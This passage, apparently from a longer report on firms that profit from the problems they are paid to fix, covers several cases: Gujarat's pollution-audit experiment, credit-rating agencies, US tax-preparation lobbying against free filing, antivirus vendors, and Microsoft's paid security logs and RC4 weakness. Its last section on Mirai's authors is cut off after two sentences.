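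The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, spent two years under new rules while the others stayed under the old ones.

| | Old system | New system | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant picks one | The researchers assign one at random | Plants cannot shop for a lenient auditor |
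| Fee | The plant negotiates and pays it | A central pool pays a fixed 45,000 rupees | The fee covers the tests and does not depend on the result |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings without warning | Auditors who invent readings risk discovery |
| Accuracy bonus, second year only | None | The fee varies from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees with accuracy | Honest work earns more |

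To measure how much auditors lied under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that had kept it. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors apparently chose figures low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

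Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 29 percentage points more readings within the limits than the engineers did. Under the new system the gap shrank to about 5 points, a fall of roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the change was not due to better auditors.

Plants responded to the new system by cutting pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audit visits. Water pollution accounted for most of the improvement, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

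Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the way the regulator punished offenders. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found the plant at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when the plant was less than 50% over. The worst polluters therefore had far more to fear from an honest report than the rest did. Better auditing might change nothing where a regulator never acts on audit reports.

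The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got the whole package. Testing the changes one at a time would have required many more plants. Some changes would also have been useless alone. With a higher fee but no back-checks, auditors could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors facing back-checks would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. And if auditors were randomly assigned but the fee stayed below the cost of the tests, they would still have reason to skip them.

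The bonus is a partial exception because it began a year after the other changes. When it started, reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But the start date was not chosen at random, so something else could have changed at the same time.

The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to bribe the engineers who check them. The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but they stress that the figures rest on strong assumptions.

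Of these experiments, the one in Gujarat comes closest to measuring entrenchment. Plants polluted less once their auditors began reporting truthfully, so the false reports had been helping the pollution last. On the five-grade scale, this resembles holding back a fix, because the auditors withheld information from the regulator that would have prompted a clean-up. But they lied to please their customers, the plants, and not because they particularly wanted the pollution to continue.

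### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit-rating agencies are in a similar position. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and investors rely on the grades, but the borrower usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. An agency that gives low grades may lose the borrower's next bond to a competitor.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether this distorts the grades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged borrowers and the other investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods could explain a constant gap, but they don't easily explain one that grows with the money involved.

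Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the securities made from bundles of loans that became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis. One team at the agency, which was business-oriented, issued the ratings, and a separate team monitored them. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the agency had staff who could produce better ratings than the ones it sold. Neither study assigned clients or fees at random, so the evidence against ratings that borrowers pay for is weaker than the evidence against Gujarat's auditors, though it points the same way.

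Reformers have mostly let companies keep choosing and paying the firms that rate or audit them. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement under which rating agencies would collect fees upfront. That makes it harder for a borrower to pay only for a rating it likes, but the borrower still decides whom to hire next time. When Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, supported making companies change auditors regularly. Congress instead created a new body to oversee auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

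### When the rule is what creates the work

Auditors also have an interest in the rules that require companies to hire them. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires an outside auditor to assess a listed company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud before they reach the accounts. Smaller companies have long complained about the cost, and Congress exempted the smallest in 2010.

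In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much wider exemption. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, pointed out in a letter to the commission that the plan would by default exempt about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC had analysed from the auditor's check. Georgiev favours simpler categories of company but opposes the proposal in its current form. Georgiev argues that Congress meant the lighter rules for newly listed companies to be temporary, while the SEC would make them permanent for any company that stays below a certain size.

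A company that uses such an exemption no longer has to buy this service from an audit firm. Audit firms therefore have a financial reason to oppose the exemption, but anyone who thinks the checks protect investors might oppose it too. Georgiev's objections concern the SEC's legal authority and the purpose of the rules, and do not depend on what auditors earn.

A dispute over internal auditors, who examine a company's controls from within, raises the same difficulty. The New York Stock Exchange proposed giving newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit function. Cohn (2026) reports in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* that the Institute of Internal Auditors asked the SEC in September to reject the plan. A delay would reduce demand for its members' work, but it might also leave new investors with less protection, so the institute's opposition doesn't show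 whether it was acting out of self-interest or concern for the public.

The benefits of section 404(b) are better evidence for judging the rule than the motives of its supporters. However much auditors earned from the rule, their case would look strong if exempt companies had to correct their accounts much more often than similar companies that paid for the check, and weak if they had to do so no more often. Either way, an exemption removes the duty to check for bad accounts without fixing them at source, so an auditor who opposes it isn't blocking a solution to the problem.

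Some firms sell help with the rules themselves, such as software that collects the paperwork a company needs for a security certificate. The rules are the problem their customers want solved, so these firms gain when the rules stay complicated. Customers would need less help if a regulator shortened the requirements or provided a simple free form. These firms also have reason to emphasize everything a customer might have missed. By contrast, an auditor whose client can hire someone else has reason to report fewer faults once the work begins, because the client doesn't want to pay for a long list of them.

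The same firm may want the law to require thorough inspections, which bring in clients, and then do superficial ones to keep those clients. Under Gujarat's old system, for example, the law made every eligible plant buy an audit, and reports sold for less than the cost of the tests. Independent assignment and back-checks helped make the auditors more truthful, though plants still had just as many rules to follow. Simplifying those rules would have saved the plants money without improving the auditors' truthfulness.

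## Tax preparation: company documents and the fight over free filing

When a government does people's paperwork for free, firms that charge to help with it can lose business. American tax-preparation companies have faced that threat for more than twenty years. Most taxpayers have to work out what they owe and send a return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), even when the IRS already has the figures from their employers. Intuit, which makes the best-selling tax program, TurboTax, and its smaller rival H&R Block charge millions of people for help. Some of the two companies' internal documents have become public, and they are better evidence of intent than the experiments could provide.

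### A promise not to compete

In 2001 a task force in the White House budget office proposed that the IRS create a free online filing service. At the time, taxpayers who wanted to file electronically had to go through a private company. Mark Forman, who led the task force, later told the news organisation ProPublica that officials had expected a large benefit at low cost.

Before the proposal, Intuit had hired an experienced lobbyist and secured a clause in a 1998 law directing the IRS to "cooperate with and encourage" private firms, according to Moynihan's *Digital Government, Public-Private Partnerships, and Administrative Burdens*, a case study that relies heavily on ProPublica's reporting. In December 2001, eight House Republicans, led by the congressman from TurboTax's home district, objected that the government had no reason to compete with an established industry.

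The IRS commissioner, Charles Rossotti, objected instead that millions of users would need help, and he doubted that Congress would ever pay for the staff. He had reason to doubt it, since the agency had lost about 18,000 employees between 1992 and 1998.

On 30 October 2002 the IRS and a group of companies led by Intuit signed the agreement that created Free File. The companies promised free federal returns to at least 60% of taxpayers, and the IRS promised not to offer a competing service. The terms were lenient for the companies. Each had to cover only 10% of taxpayers and could choose them by age, income or state. Each could also charge for state returns and sell customers other products. The free offers did not have to appear anywhere except on a single IRS web page.

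### The year everyone qualified

About 2.7 million people used Free File in its first year, 2003. The next year TaxAct, a small member of the group, offered free federal filing to everyone, hoping to sell them extras. Intuit and H&R Block matched the offer, and the number of users reached 5.1 million in 2005.

TaxAct's president, Lance Dunn, later testified that Intuit had asked the other companies to restrict their offers. Intuit did not respond when ProPublica asked about this. The IRS, meanwhile, asked the Justice Department whether it could stop companies from offering free returns to everyone. The department replied in May 2005 that an agreement among the companies to limit their free offers would probably be illegal price fixing, but that the IRS could impose the limit itself.

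The new agreement, made that October, confined Free File to the 70% of taxpayers with the lowest incomes. This was nominally an expansion from 60%, but companies could no longer advertise free returns for everyone. Bert DuMars, the IRS's head of electronic filing, wrote to the companies in 2006 that continued growth in free filing "could cause many vendors to go out of business". He also mentioned stock analysts' warnings about the companies' future profits. This is a clear example of regulatory capture, because the agency gave the companies' income as its reason for restricting a public benefit.

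Use of Free File fell by more than a million the following season. Moynihan reports that by 2020, 70% of taxpayers were eligible for Free File and about 3% used it. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) estimated that more than 14 million eligible people may have paid to file in 2019, which is about five times the number who used Free File that year. Some may have wanted features that the free version lacked.

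### What the companies wrote down

Intuit called any government attempt to make filing easier "encroachment". Confidential slides for a 2007 board meeting, obtained by ProPublica, mention a decade of proposals for IRS software or a system without returns, followed by the words "All were stopped". A plan for 2014–15 covered how to "leverage trade groups" and place opinion pieces in the press. Another document proposed adding a ban on IRS spending to an appropriations bill. Within a few years, Congress had banned using funds to send anyone a "proposed final return", meaning a pre-filled return.

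The dates in the Gilead case fitted both an innocent and a guilty explanation. Intuit's documents leave much less room for doubt, because they show that its managers planned a campaign against free public filing and presented the defeat of earlier proposals to the board. But the documents can't show that Intuit's efforts defeated each proposal, and lobbyists have a reason to take credit. The managers may also have sincerely thought government filing would be bad for taxpayers.

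That defence is weaker for how the companies treated Free File, because they had promised to provide it. H&R Block told customer-service staff in written guidance, "We want to send users to our paid products before the free product", according to ProPublica. Both companies also added code to their Free File pages that hid the pages from search engines such as Google.

A taxpayer who searched for free filing was therefore likely to find TurboTax Free Edition, a separate product that Intuit launched in 2007. Anyone could start a return in it, but entering something as common as unemployment income triggered a prompt to upgrade to a paid version before filing. Former employees told ProPublica that Intuit placed this prompt late in the process because people would rather pay than start again. Many of these customers could have filed the same return at no charge through Free File, sometimes with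 Intuit's own software.

One former employee recalled a 2017 meeting at which colleagues laughed when a newcomer suggested a pop-up message to direct eligible customers to Free File. This is one person's memory, so it is weaker evidence than H&R Block's written instructions. Intuit denied wrongdoing and said that it had always been "clear and fair" with customers and had raised its spending on search advertisements for Free File by nearly 80% in a year.

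In April 2019, Congress was about to make Free File permanent by law, but it dropped the provision after ProPublica's first reports. That December, the IRS and the companies revised their agreement, removing the IRS's promise not to compete and forbidding the companies to hide their free offers. Use of Free File rose by 50% between 2019 and 2020, which suggests that hiding the offers had reduced use, though the publicity probably contributed to the rise too. H&R Block announced in 2020 that it would leave the programme, and Intuit followed in 2021.

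### A ruling that did not clear the advertising

The FTC filed a complaint in 2022 over Intuit's ads for "free" TurboTax. A federal court in California refused to stop the ads while the case continued, so the FTC turned to its own administrative judge, who found that the ads were likely to mislead a significant minority of consumers. The commissioners agreed in January 2024 and barred Intuit for 20 years from advertising any product as free unless it met detailed conditions.

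On 20 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, voided that order. It held in *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission* (Jones, 2026) that the Constitution reserves deceptive-advertising claims for the ordinary courts, so the FTC could not decide this one itself. The court refused to dismiss the case and did not rule on whether the advertisements were deceptive.

The judges may have doubted the FTC's case. Jones called the order "remarkably broad", and the panel had seemed sceptical at a 2024 hearing that Intuit misled anyone, according to Law360's *Intuit v. FTC*. The Justice Department (2026) decided in June not to take the case to the Supreme Court, but noted that the FTC can still sue in federal court. Intuit had already agreed to a separate $141 million settlement over TurboTax, which does not establish deception either. Public Citizen's *House Republicans do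 the Bidding of Big Tax Prep* mentions that settlement, whose payments began in May 2023.

### Direct File's two seasons

The IRS launched its own free service, Direct File, in 2024. It accepted 140,803 returns from 12 states that year and 296,531 from 25 states in 2025. Direct File handled only fairly simple returns. Users had to enter many figures themselves, although in 2025 the service began to import some information the IRS already held.

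The figures for 2025 come from the Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) and TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026).

| | Direct File | Free File |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible taxpayers | 32 million | 98 million |
| Returns | 296,531 | 2.7 million |
| Returns as a share of those eligible | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Cost to the government | At least $41 million | Little |

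Critics of Direct File had a point about its low use. Of the 751,000 people who registered for it in 2025, 59% did not file through it, some because they discovered they were ineligible. Free File, despite its restrictions, attracted 2.7 million people in its first year. Direct File's managers blamed the low use on a lack of outreach and on news reports in February 2025 that the service had already closed.

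Direct File cost at least $138 per accepted return, according to the Treasury. TIGTA found that the program had cost $16.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year up to May, far below the IRS's estimate of $61.2 million for the full year. Accounting Today's *IRS overestimated Direct File costs before ending program* contrasts TIGTA's figure with the Treasury's, but the underlying totals cover different periods, and both omit some support costs.

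Cost per return is also a poor way to judge a new website, because much of the expense is the same however many people use it. If 3 million people had filed for the same $41 million, each return would have cost less than $14, though more users would have needed more support staff. Merici Vinton, Direct File's former deputy head, made this argument in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025), saying that the government had killed the service "before hitting scale".

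People disagree about how satisfied Direct File's users were. One of its designers, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Goodbye IRS Direct File, Hello Inefficiency*, described them as almost unanimously thrilled. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *This Tax Day, Direct File Should Stay Dead* points to significant complaints in more than 450 pages of users' comments. Both have a stake in the argument. The IRS sent no survey to people who gave up before filing, so its surveys would have missed many of the least satisfied. Similarly, 98.4% of the Free File users surveyed in 2025 said they would use it again, but that survey didn't reach people who never found the program.

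In October 2025 the Treasury announced it would suspend Direct File, citing low use, high costs and the burden on the IRS. Postal Employee Network's *FYI* (2026) reports that an IRS manager told the participating states on 3 November that the service would not be available in 2026 and had no future launch date. Free File continues under an agreement that runs until October 2029. Its eight remaining companies can still charge for state returns but may no longer sell users anything else.

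### Should the tax collector prepare the return?

Opponents also objected on principle. In December 2024, 29 House Republicans asked President-elect Donald Trump to end Direct File. They argued that the IRS would become "tax assessor, collector, preparer, and enforcer", NOTUS reports. Intuit had long made the same argument, and so had Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who sponsored bills to make Free File permanent.

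An agency that collects taxes does have a conflict of interest in helping people file, because it might do little to help them find deductions. The conflict is most serious for pre-filled returns, where taxpayers may accept the agency's figures without checking them. With Direct File, taxpayers answered the questions themselves, and anyone who distrusted it could use something else. Commercial preparers also have a conflict, since they earn more when customers believe they need a more expensive product.

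### How much of this did lobbying cause?

The lobbying totals may overstate what was spent on free filing. Shaw (2025), in *GOP Moves to Kill Direct File Following Intuit’s Lobbying Surge*, wrote that Intuit spent a record $3.72 million in 2024 to kill Direct File, but that figure appears to cover the company's lobbying on every subject. Federal law does not require companies to divide their lobbying costs by issue, Fortune (2023) explained. It counted $39.3 million spent since 2006 by Intuit, H&R Block and the conservative group Americans for Tax Reform on "free-file" and other matters.

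The American Prospect reported that Intuit spent $240,000 lobbying Congress on tax-related issues in the first quarter of 2025. Its lobbying spending on all issues averaged about $1 million a quarter over the first nine months of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Prep, GOP-Aligned Groups Lobby to End IRS’ Direct File* (2025). The "tax-related" category covers more than free filing, but lobbying totals leave out other ways of gaining influence, such as the $1 million Intuit gave to Trump's inauguration.

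Many other countries have return-free filing, in which the government calculates the tax and most people rarely file anything. Sweden and Denmark, for example, send taxpayers returns that are already filled in. The technology works in those countries, so it can't be the reason that Americans still prepare their own returns.

But the United States differs from these countries in more than lobbying. American tax credits can depend on facts the IRS doesn't know, such as where a child lived during the year, and Moynihan partly blames the complexity of the tax code for the absence of return-free filing. Ronald Reagan proposed it without success in the 1980s, long before Intuit hired its chief lobbyist, although other tax preparers were already in business.

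California is a closer comparison because it faced the same industry. In 2005 the state began a trial of ReadyReturn, a return-free option for residents with simple taxes. Intuit lobbied hard against it, but the trial succeeded and the state kept parts of it. The episode made Mark Everson, then the IRS commissioner, wary of a federal service because, he said, the industry would "go to war" over it. Lobbying can therefore succeed without winning a vote if it persuades officials that a proposal isn't worth the fight.

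At the federal level, the industry's influence is clearest in the 2005 limits, because the IRS itself put the reason for them in writing the following year. Its influence was also strong in 2002, though Rossotti's worry about staffing might have stopped a public filing service anyway. After 2019 the IRS was free to compete, but it did not until a Democratic Congress paid for a study in 2022 and the Biden administration asked for a trial. Direct File then opened and expanded despite Intuit's record spending.

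Moynihan (2026), in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, says that Sam Corcos, an official in Trump's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency, ordered the IRS to end Direct File after meeting industry representatives. Department officials had praised the project until then, Moynihan says in *What the death of Direct File tells us about state capacity*. The sequence suggests that the industry had some influence, but it doesn't show what anyone said at the meeting. Moynihan also openly supports Direct File.

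Many Republicans needed little persuading to oppose Direct File. Conservative groups had campaigned for years to shrink the IRS, and Brookings' *The battle over Direct File* attributes the party's opposition both to industry lobbying and to a dislike of expanding public services. Of the 29 lawmakers who wrote to Trump, 27 had received a combined $1.8 million in contributions linked to the industry, an average of only about $67,000 each over their careers. Companies also tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. On this evidence, lobbying did much to shape Free File and keep the IRS out of the market in the 2000s, but a change of government might have been enough to end Direct File in 2025 even without lobbying.

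### Where the conduct falls on the scale

Most of this conduct belongs to the third grade, blocking someone else's fix. The companies secured a promise that the government would not compete with them, and Intuit worked to make that promise law. Hiding Free File was closer to holding back a fix, because the companies already had the free product and kept it from people entitled to it.

There is also some evidence of exaggeration. Former Intuit employees told ProPublica that TurboTax showed animations of a line-by-line check of a return that it wasn't performing, and that this was partly meant to reinforce customers' anxiety about tax. Intuit said the design was meant to give customers peace of mind. Nothing here shows that the companies caused the original problem. Congress wrote the complicated tax code, and simply earning money from it belongs to the first grade.

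This was possible partly because the fix had to come from the government, which could promise not to provide it. Two companies prepared 81% of the returns that individuals filed with tax software in 2019, so they stood to gain much more from a campaign than any single taxpayer would lose. The government also left the free alternative, Free File, to companies that lost sales whenever people used it. Taxpayers could not easily tell Free File from products with similar names. The IRS could have explained the difference, but it stopped paying to publicise the programme after 2014 and stopped surveying its users, even though only half of them used it again the next year.

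## Computer security: antivirus sellers, Microsoft and criminal cases

Taxpayers who wanted a free alternative to tax software depended on the government, but computer users got free antivirus protection from Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on most of their machines. Microsoft also sells security products to businesses, partly to protect its own software. This makes it the closest precedent for an AI developer that sells protection for AI systems. Before Microsoft entered the market, though, people mostly suspected the antivirus companies.

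### Do antivirus companies write viruses?

Nobody has publicly documented a case of an established antivirus company releasing a virus to increase its sales, though people have suspected it almost since the products went on sale in the 1980s. The companies have the skill to write viruses, and customers would stop renewing their subscriptions if new viruses stopped appearing.

An antivirus company would also gain little by writing viruses, because criminals already produce more than enough malicious software. Wyden (2025), a letter to the FTC from Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, cites an official count of over 5,000 ransomware attacks in 2024, about twice as many as in 2022. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A company that wrote one more virus would hardly change demand and would share any extra sales with its competitors, but it would bear all the risk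 of being caught.

Exaggerating a threat is much safer for a seller than creating one. In early 1992 John McAfee, who founded the antivirus company McAfee, told reporters that a virus called Michelangelo might strike as many as 5 million computers on 6 March. Many people bought antivirus software, and on the day the virus damaged only thousands of computers. The estimate was good for business, but that doesn't prove it was dishonest. Some computers escaped because their owners had followed the warnings and removed the virus in time.

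The best-known modern accusation is that Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, sabotaged its competitors. In August 2015, Reuters reported the claims of two unnamed former employees (story reproduced in iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*). They said that for more than ten years the company had tricked rivals' products into treating harmless files as dangerous, and that its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks. They did not accuse the company of infecting the public with viruses.

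The alleged trick exploited the way antivirus companies share information. Kaspersky's engineers would take an important file found on ordinary computers, insert malicious-looking code, and send the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal, a Google service that passes suspicious files to security companies. Rival products would start flagging it. If the altered file looked enough like the original, they would flag the original too, and might disable it on their customers' computers.

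Someone certainly altered copies of harmless files in ways that led antivirus programs to quarantine the originals. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code because it resembled an altered copy, and Microsoft's researchers later found thousands of other doctored files. AVG, another antivirus company, received waves of them for about four years. But Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and the former employees declined to describe any particular attack in detail. Kaspersky denied the allegations and said it had been a victim itself in November 2012.

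Kaspersky had carried out one such test openly. In 2010 it described an experiment in which it labelled ten harmless files as malicious and submitted them to VirusTotal. Within about ten days, up to 14 other companies had also labelled at least some of them dangerous. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test to expose rivals who copied others' verdicts. He doubted that Kaspersky had gone further, and questioned the timing of the accusation, which came as relations between Russia and the United States were deteriorating.

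Two weeks after its first story, Reuters reported on emails in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to threaten a rival. His company questioned whether the emails were genuine. Even if they were, they would not show that he carried out the threat. If the whole allegation were true, the company would have harmed competitors and their customers by making the customers' protection less reliable, but it would not have created the viruses it was paid to stop.

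### Antivirus companies against built-in protection

Microsoft began competing with the antivirus companies in May 2006, when it launched a security service called OneCare for $49.95 a year. That autumn the companies objected to two features of Microsoft's next operating system, Windows Vista. One, PatchGuard, stopped programs on 64-bit computers from altering the kernel, the core of the operating system. Malicious programs altered the kernel to hide themselves, but some security products also altered it to watch for attacks. The other was a security status screen that rivals could not replace with their own.

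In October, McAfee argued in a full-page *Financial Times* advertisement that computers would be less safe if one company controlled both the operating system and its protection, because a single failure could expose nearly everyone. Symantec, the largest antivirus seller, took similar complaints to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. Microsoft answered that any exception for security companies would also give attackers a way in, and that its own security products had to obey the same rule. But within two weeks of the advertisement, Microsoft promised to give outside companies approved ways to work with the kernel and to let them turn off duplicate alerts.

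Sophos, a smaller British competitor, said that its products worked without altering the kernel and that Microsoft did not need to open PatchGuard to anyone. This weakens the claim that the new rule made good protection impossible, and suggests that McAfee and Symantec were partly defending the way they had built their products. They were trying to weaken someone else's fix, which is the third grade of conduct, but they also had reason to fear a dominant company that had just started selling a competing service.

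OneCare did not sell well. Microsoft replaced it in 2009 with a free program, and in 2012 built full antivirus protection, called Defender, into Windows 8. From then on, new Windows computers came with protection that users once had to buy.

Kaspersky revived the dispute in November 2016, when Eugene Kaspersky wrote on his blog that upgrades to Windows 10 were switching off other companies' antivirus programs and turning on Defender. He also complained that Microsoft now gave outside developers only days to test their products on a finished version of Windows, compared with up to two months before. Russia's competition authority opened a case, and in June 2017 Kaspersky also complained to the European Commission and Germany's competition authority.

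Microsoft admitted it had temporarily disabled parts of some antivirus programs during an upgrade, but said it did so only when they were incompatible, and that about 95% of Windows 10 computers with other antivirus software had a compatible version. In August 2017, Microsoft agreed to give antivirus developers more time and to let them show their own renewal notices when a subscription was about to run out. Kaspersky then withdrew its complaints. The renewal notices mattered commercially because Defender took over when a subscription lapsed.

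Kaspersky also argued that Defender was a worse product and that driving out independent companies would leave users with weaker protection. The claim about quality was plausible in 2016, but by 2019 the German testing laboratory AV-Test was giving Defender full marks. The argument for independent companies is harder to dismiss, because if Microsoft supplied both Windows and all its security software, fewer outsiders would be looking for Microsoft's mistakes.

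Giving outsiders deep access also has risks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, whose software runs in the kernel, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft told the *Wall Street Journal* that it could not close the kernel as Apple had done, because it had agreed with the European Commission in 2009 to give rival security products the same access as its own. Critics replied that Microsoft could still move all security software, including its own, out of the kernel. So a rule that protects competition can make it harder to fix a problem at its source, though it need not prevent a fix.

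### The log that revealed the 2023 intrusion

Microsoft gave home users free antivirus protection but kept charging organisations for some of its best security features. In 2023 one of these paid features revealed a serious intrusion into Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American investigation, describes the intrusion.

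When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let them use it to open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021.

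The hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the State Department did because it used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens items in a mailbox. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to look for unusual entries. On 16 June 2023 they saw several alerts. The rule had produced false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

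The State Department could see this log only because it had bought Microsoft's top government licence, G5. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint warning from the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI, said the agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion.

Organisations with cheaper licences could not have detected the hack the same way. KEYT's *Microsoft is giving out free cybersecurity tools after an alleged Chinese hack* reports that, according to the security company Volexity, one victim, a human rights group, could not detect the hackers because it did not pay for the premium licence. In Insurance Journal's *Microsoft Under Fire After Hacks of State and Commerce Departments* (2023), Volexity's president, Steven Adair, said of trying to investigate for a client without the premium logs, "We basically became a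 spectator at that point."

At the time, Microsoft listed its top business package at $57 per user a month and the one below it at $36. At those prices, an organisation with 1,000 employees would have paid about $250,000 a year more for the top package, which also added many other features.

One plausible reason for charging is that detailed logs take up storage and customers differ in how much they want to keep. By the logic of damaged goods, Microsoft also had a reason to leave the log out of the cheaper package even if it cost almost nothing to include, because organisations that feared spies would then pay for the more expensive one. Without Microsoft's internal documents, we can't tell how much each reason mattered.

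Officials were pressing Microsoft to stop charging extra for a security feature even before the alleged Chinese hack that became public in July 2023. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said her agency and Microsoft had worked on the change for over a year. When the hack became public, Senator Ron Wyden compared the charge to "selling a car and then charging extra for seatbelts and airbags". Microsoft at first said only that it was "evaluating feedback" and was "open to other models" (SC Media, 2023). On 19 July, a week after the official warning about the hack, it agreed to offer the feature free. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Offers Free Security Feature After Alleged China Hack* (2023) attributes the decision to pressure from American cybersecurity officials.

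In *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, Microsoft promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log that had been reserved for premium customers. It also promised to keep standard customers' logs for 180 days instead of 90. According to CISA, Microsoft extended the new logs to all civilian federal agencies in early 2024, regardless of licence, after a trial with a few agencies. Premium customers kept other advantages, such as longer storage and tools for judging how far an intrusion had spread.

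The earlier talks may have prepared the change, but the timing suggests that publicity brought it about and that the cost of the logs was not prohibitive. The review board later recommended that all cloud companies provide basic logs at no extra charge. The recommendation was not binding, unlike the laws some governments have passed to require free security updates.

A log is more like an alarm than the seatbelt Wyden compared it to, because it would not have stopped the hackers from getting in. Microsoft fixed the underlying problem for every customer by blocking the forged tokens and replacing the stolen key. But it had charged customers for the logs that could show them its service had failed. That comes close to holding back a fix, the second grade of conduct, since intruders can stay longer when their victims can't see them.

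### "An arsonist selling firefighting services"

Microsoft's security business is large enough to affect its decisions. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in January 2023 that security products had brought in more than $20 billion over the previous year, roughly a tenth of the company's revenue. In a letter in September 2025, Senator Ron Wyden argued that Microsoft had built this business instead of making its software secure, and had become "like an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims". He asked the FTC to investigate.

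Wyden's main example was a 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, one of the largest non-profit hospital systems in the United States. A contractor using an Ascension laptop clicked a malicious link in results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The hackers moved from the laptop to the server that managed Ascension's user accounts, and from there sent ransomware to thousands of computers. They also stole data on 5.6 million patients.

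They got that far with a technique called Kerberoasting. On a typical Windows network, any user can ask for a ticket to a service such as a database. The network encrypts part of the ticket with a key derived from the password of the account that runs the service. An attacker can copy the ticket to another computer and guess passwords there until one unlocks it. Guessing is much faster if the network uses RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s. Some of the accounts exposed this way have wide powers over the network.

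Windows also supports a much safer method, but it still accepted RC4 by default more than a decade after experts began warning against it. It also did not require passwords long enough to make guessing impractical. Wyden's staff raised the problem with Microsoft in July 2024. That October, Microsoft published technical advice and promised an update to disable RC4, but it had not released the update eleven months later.

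Microsoft responded that RC4 accounted for less than 0.1% of its traffic and that disabling it completely "would break many customer systems" (Reuters, *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'*, 2025). It planned to turn RC4 off by default in certain products from early 2026 and to add protections for existing installations. The FTC confirmed receiving Wyden's letter but would not comment further.

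The fear of breaking old systems is a serious reason for delay, especially in hospitals. The figure for traffic is less reassuring, because an attacker can request an RC4 ticket even on a network that seldom uses RC4. Microsoft could also have changed the default sooner and let customers with old equipment switch RC4 back on, though some would not have known they needed it until something stopped working.

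Microsoft did earn money from this danger, since one of its premium products, Defender for Identity, detects signs of Kerberoasting. That gave it an incentive, but neither Wyden's letter nor the official review presents evidence that Microsoft deliberately left a flaw in place to sell protection. The review board criticised a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security and risk management, and recommended that managers consider postponing new features until security improved. Customers are just as exposed whether a company neglects security to build features or to sell them protection.

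ProPublica reported in November 2024 that Microsoft gave federal agencies free, limited-time upgrades to its premium security products after the White House asked technology companies for help with security in 2021. Former employees said the company expected agencies to start paying when the free period ended, because switching to a competitor would be costly and difficult. Microsoft said its only aim was to respond to an urgent government request. The upgrades improved the agencies' security but also made them more dependent on a paid product.

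The free antivirus program is evidence against the idea that Microsoft simply profits from insecurity. Microsoft probably charged large organisations but not home users because home users blamed Windows for viruses and few would pay for OneCare, whereas large organisations had security budgets and would have found it hard to switch to other software. Wyden said Microsoft had a near-monopoly over the software that organisations run on, and argued that they had to keep using it even after being hacked. If he is right, Microsoft has less reason to worry about its reputation than it would in a competitive market.

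### Attackers who sold protection

The arson metaphor that critics use for Microsoft fits Paras Jha and Josiah White much better, because they wrote the Mirai malware and also ran a protection company, ProTraf Solutions. Jha was its president and White its only other employee, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017).

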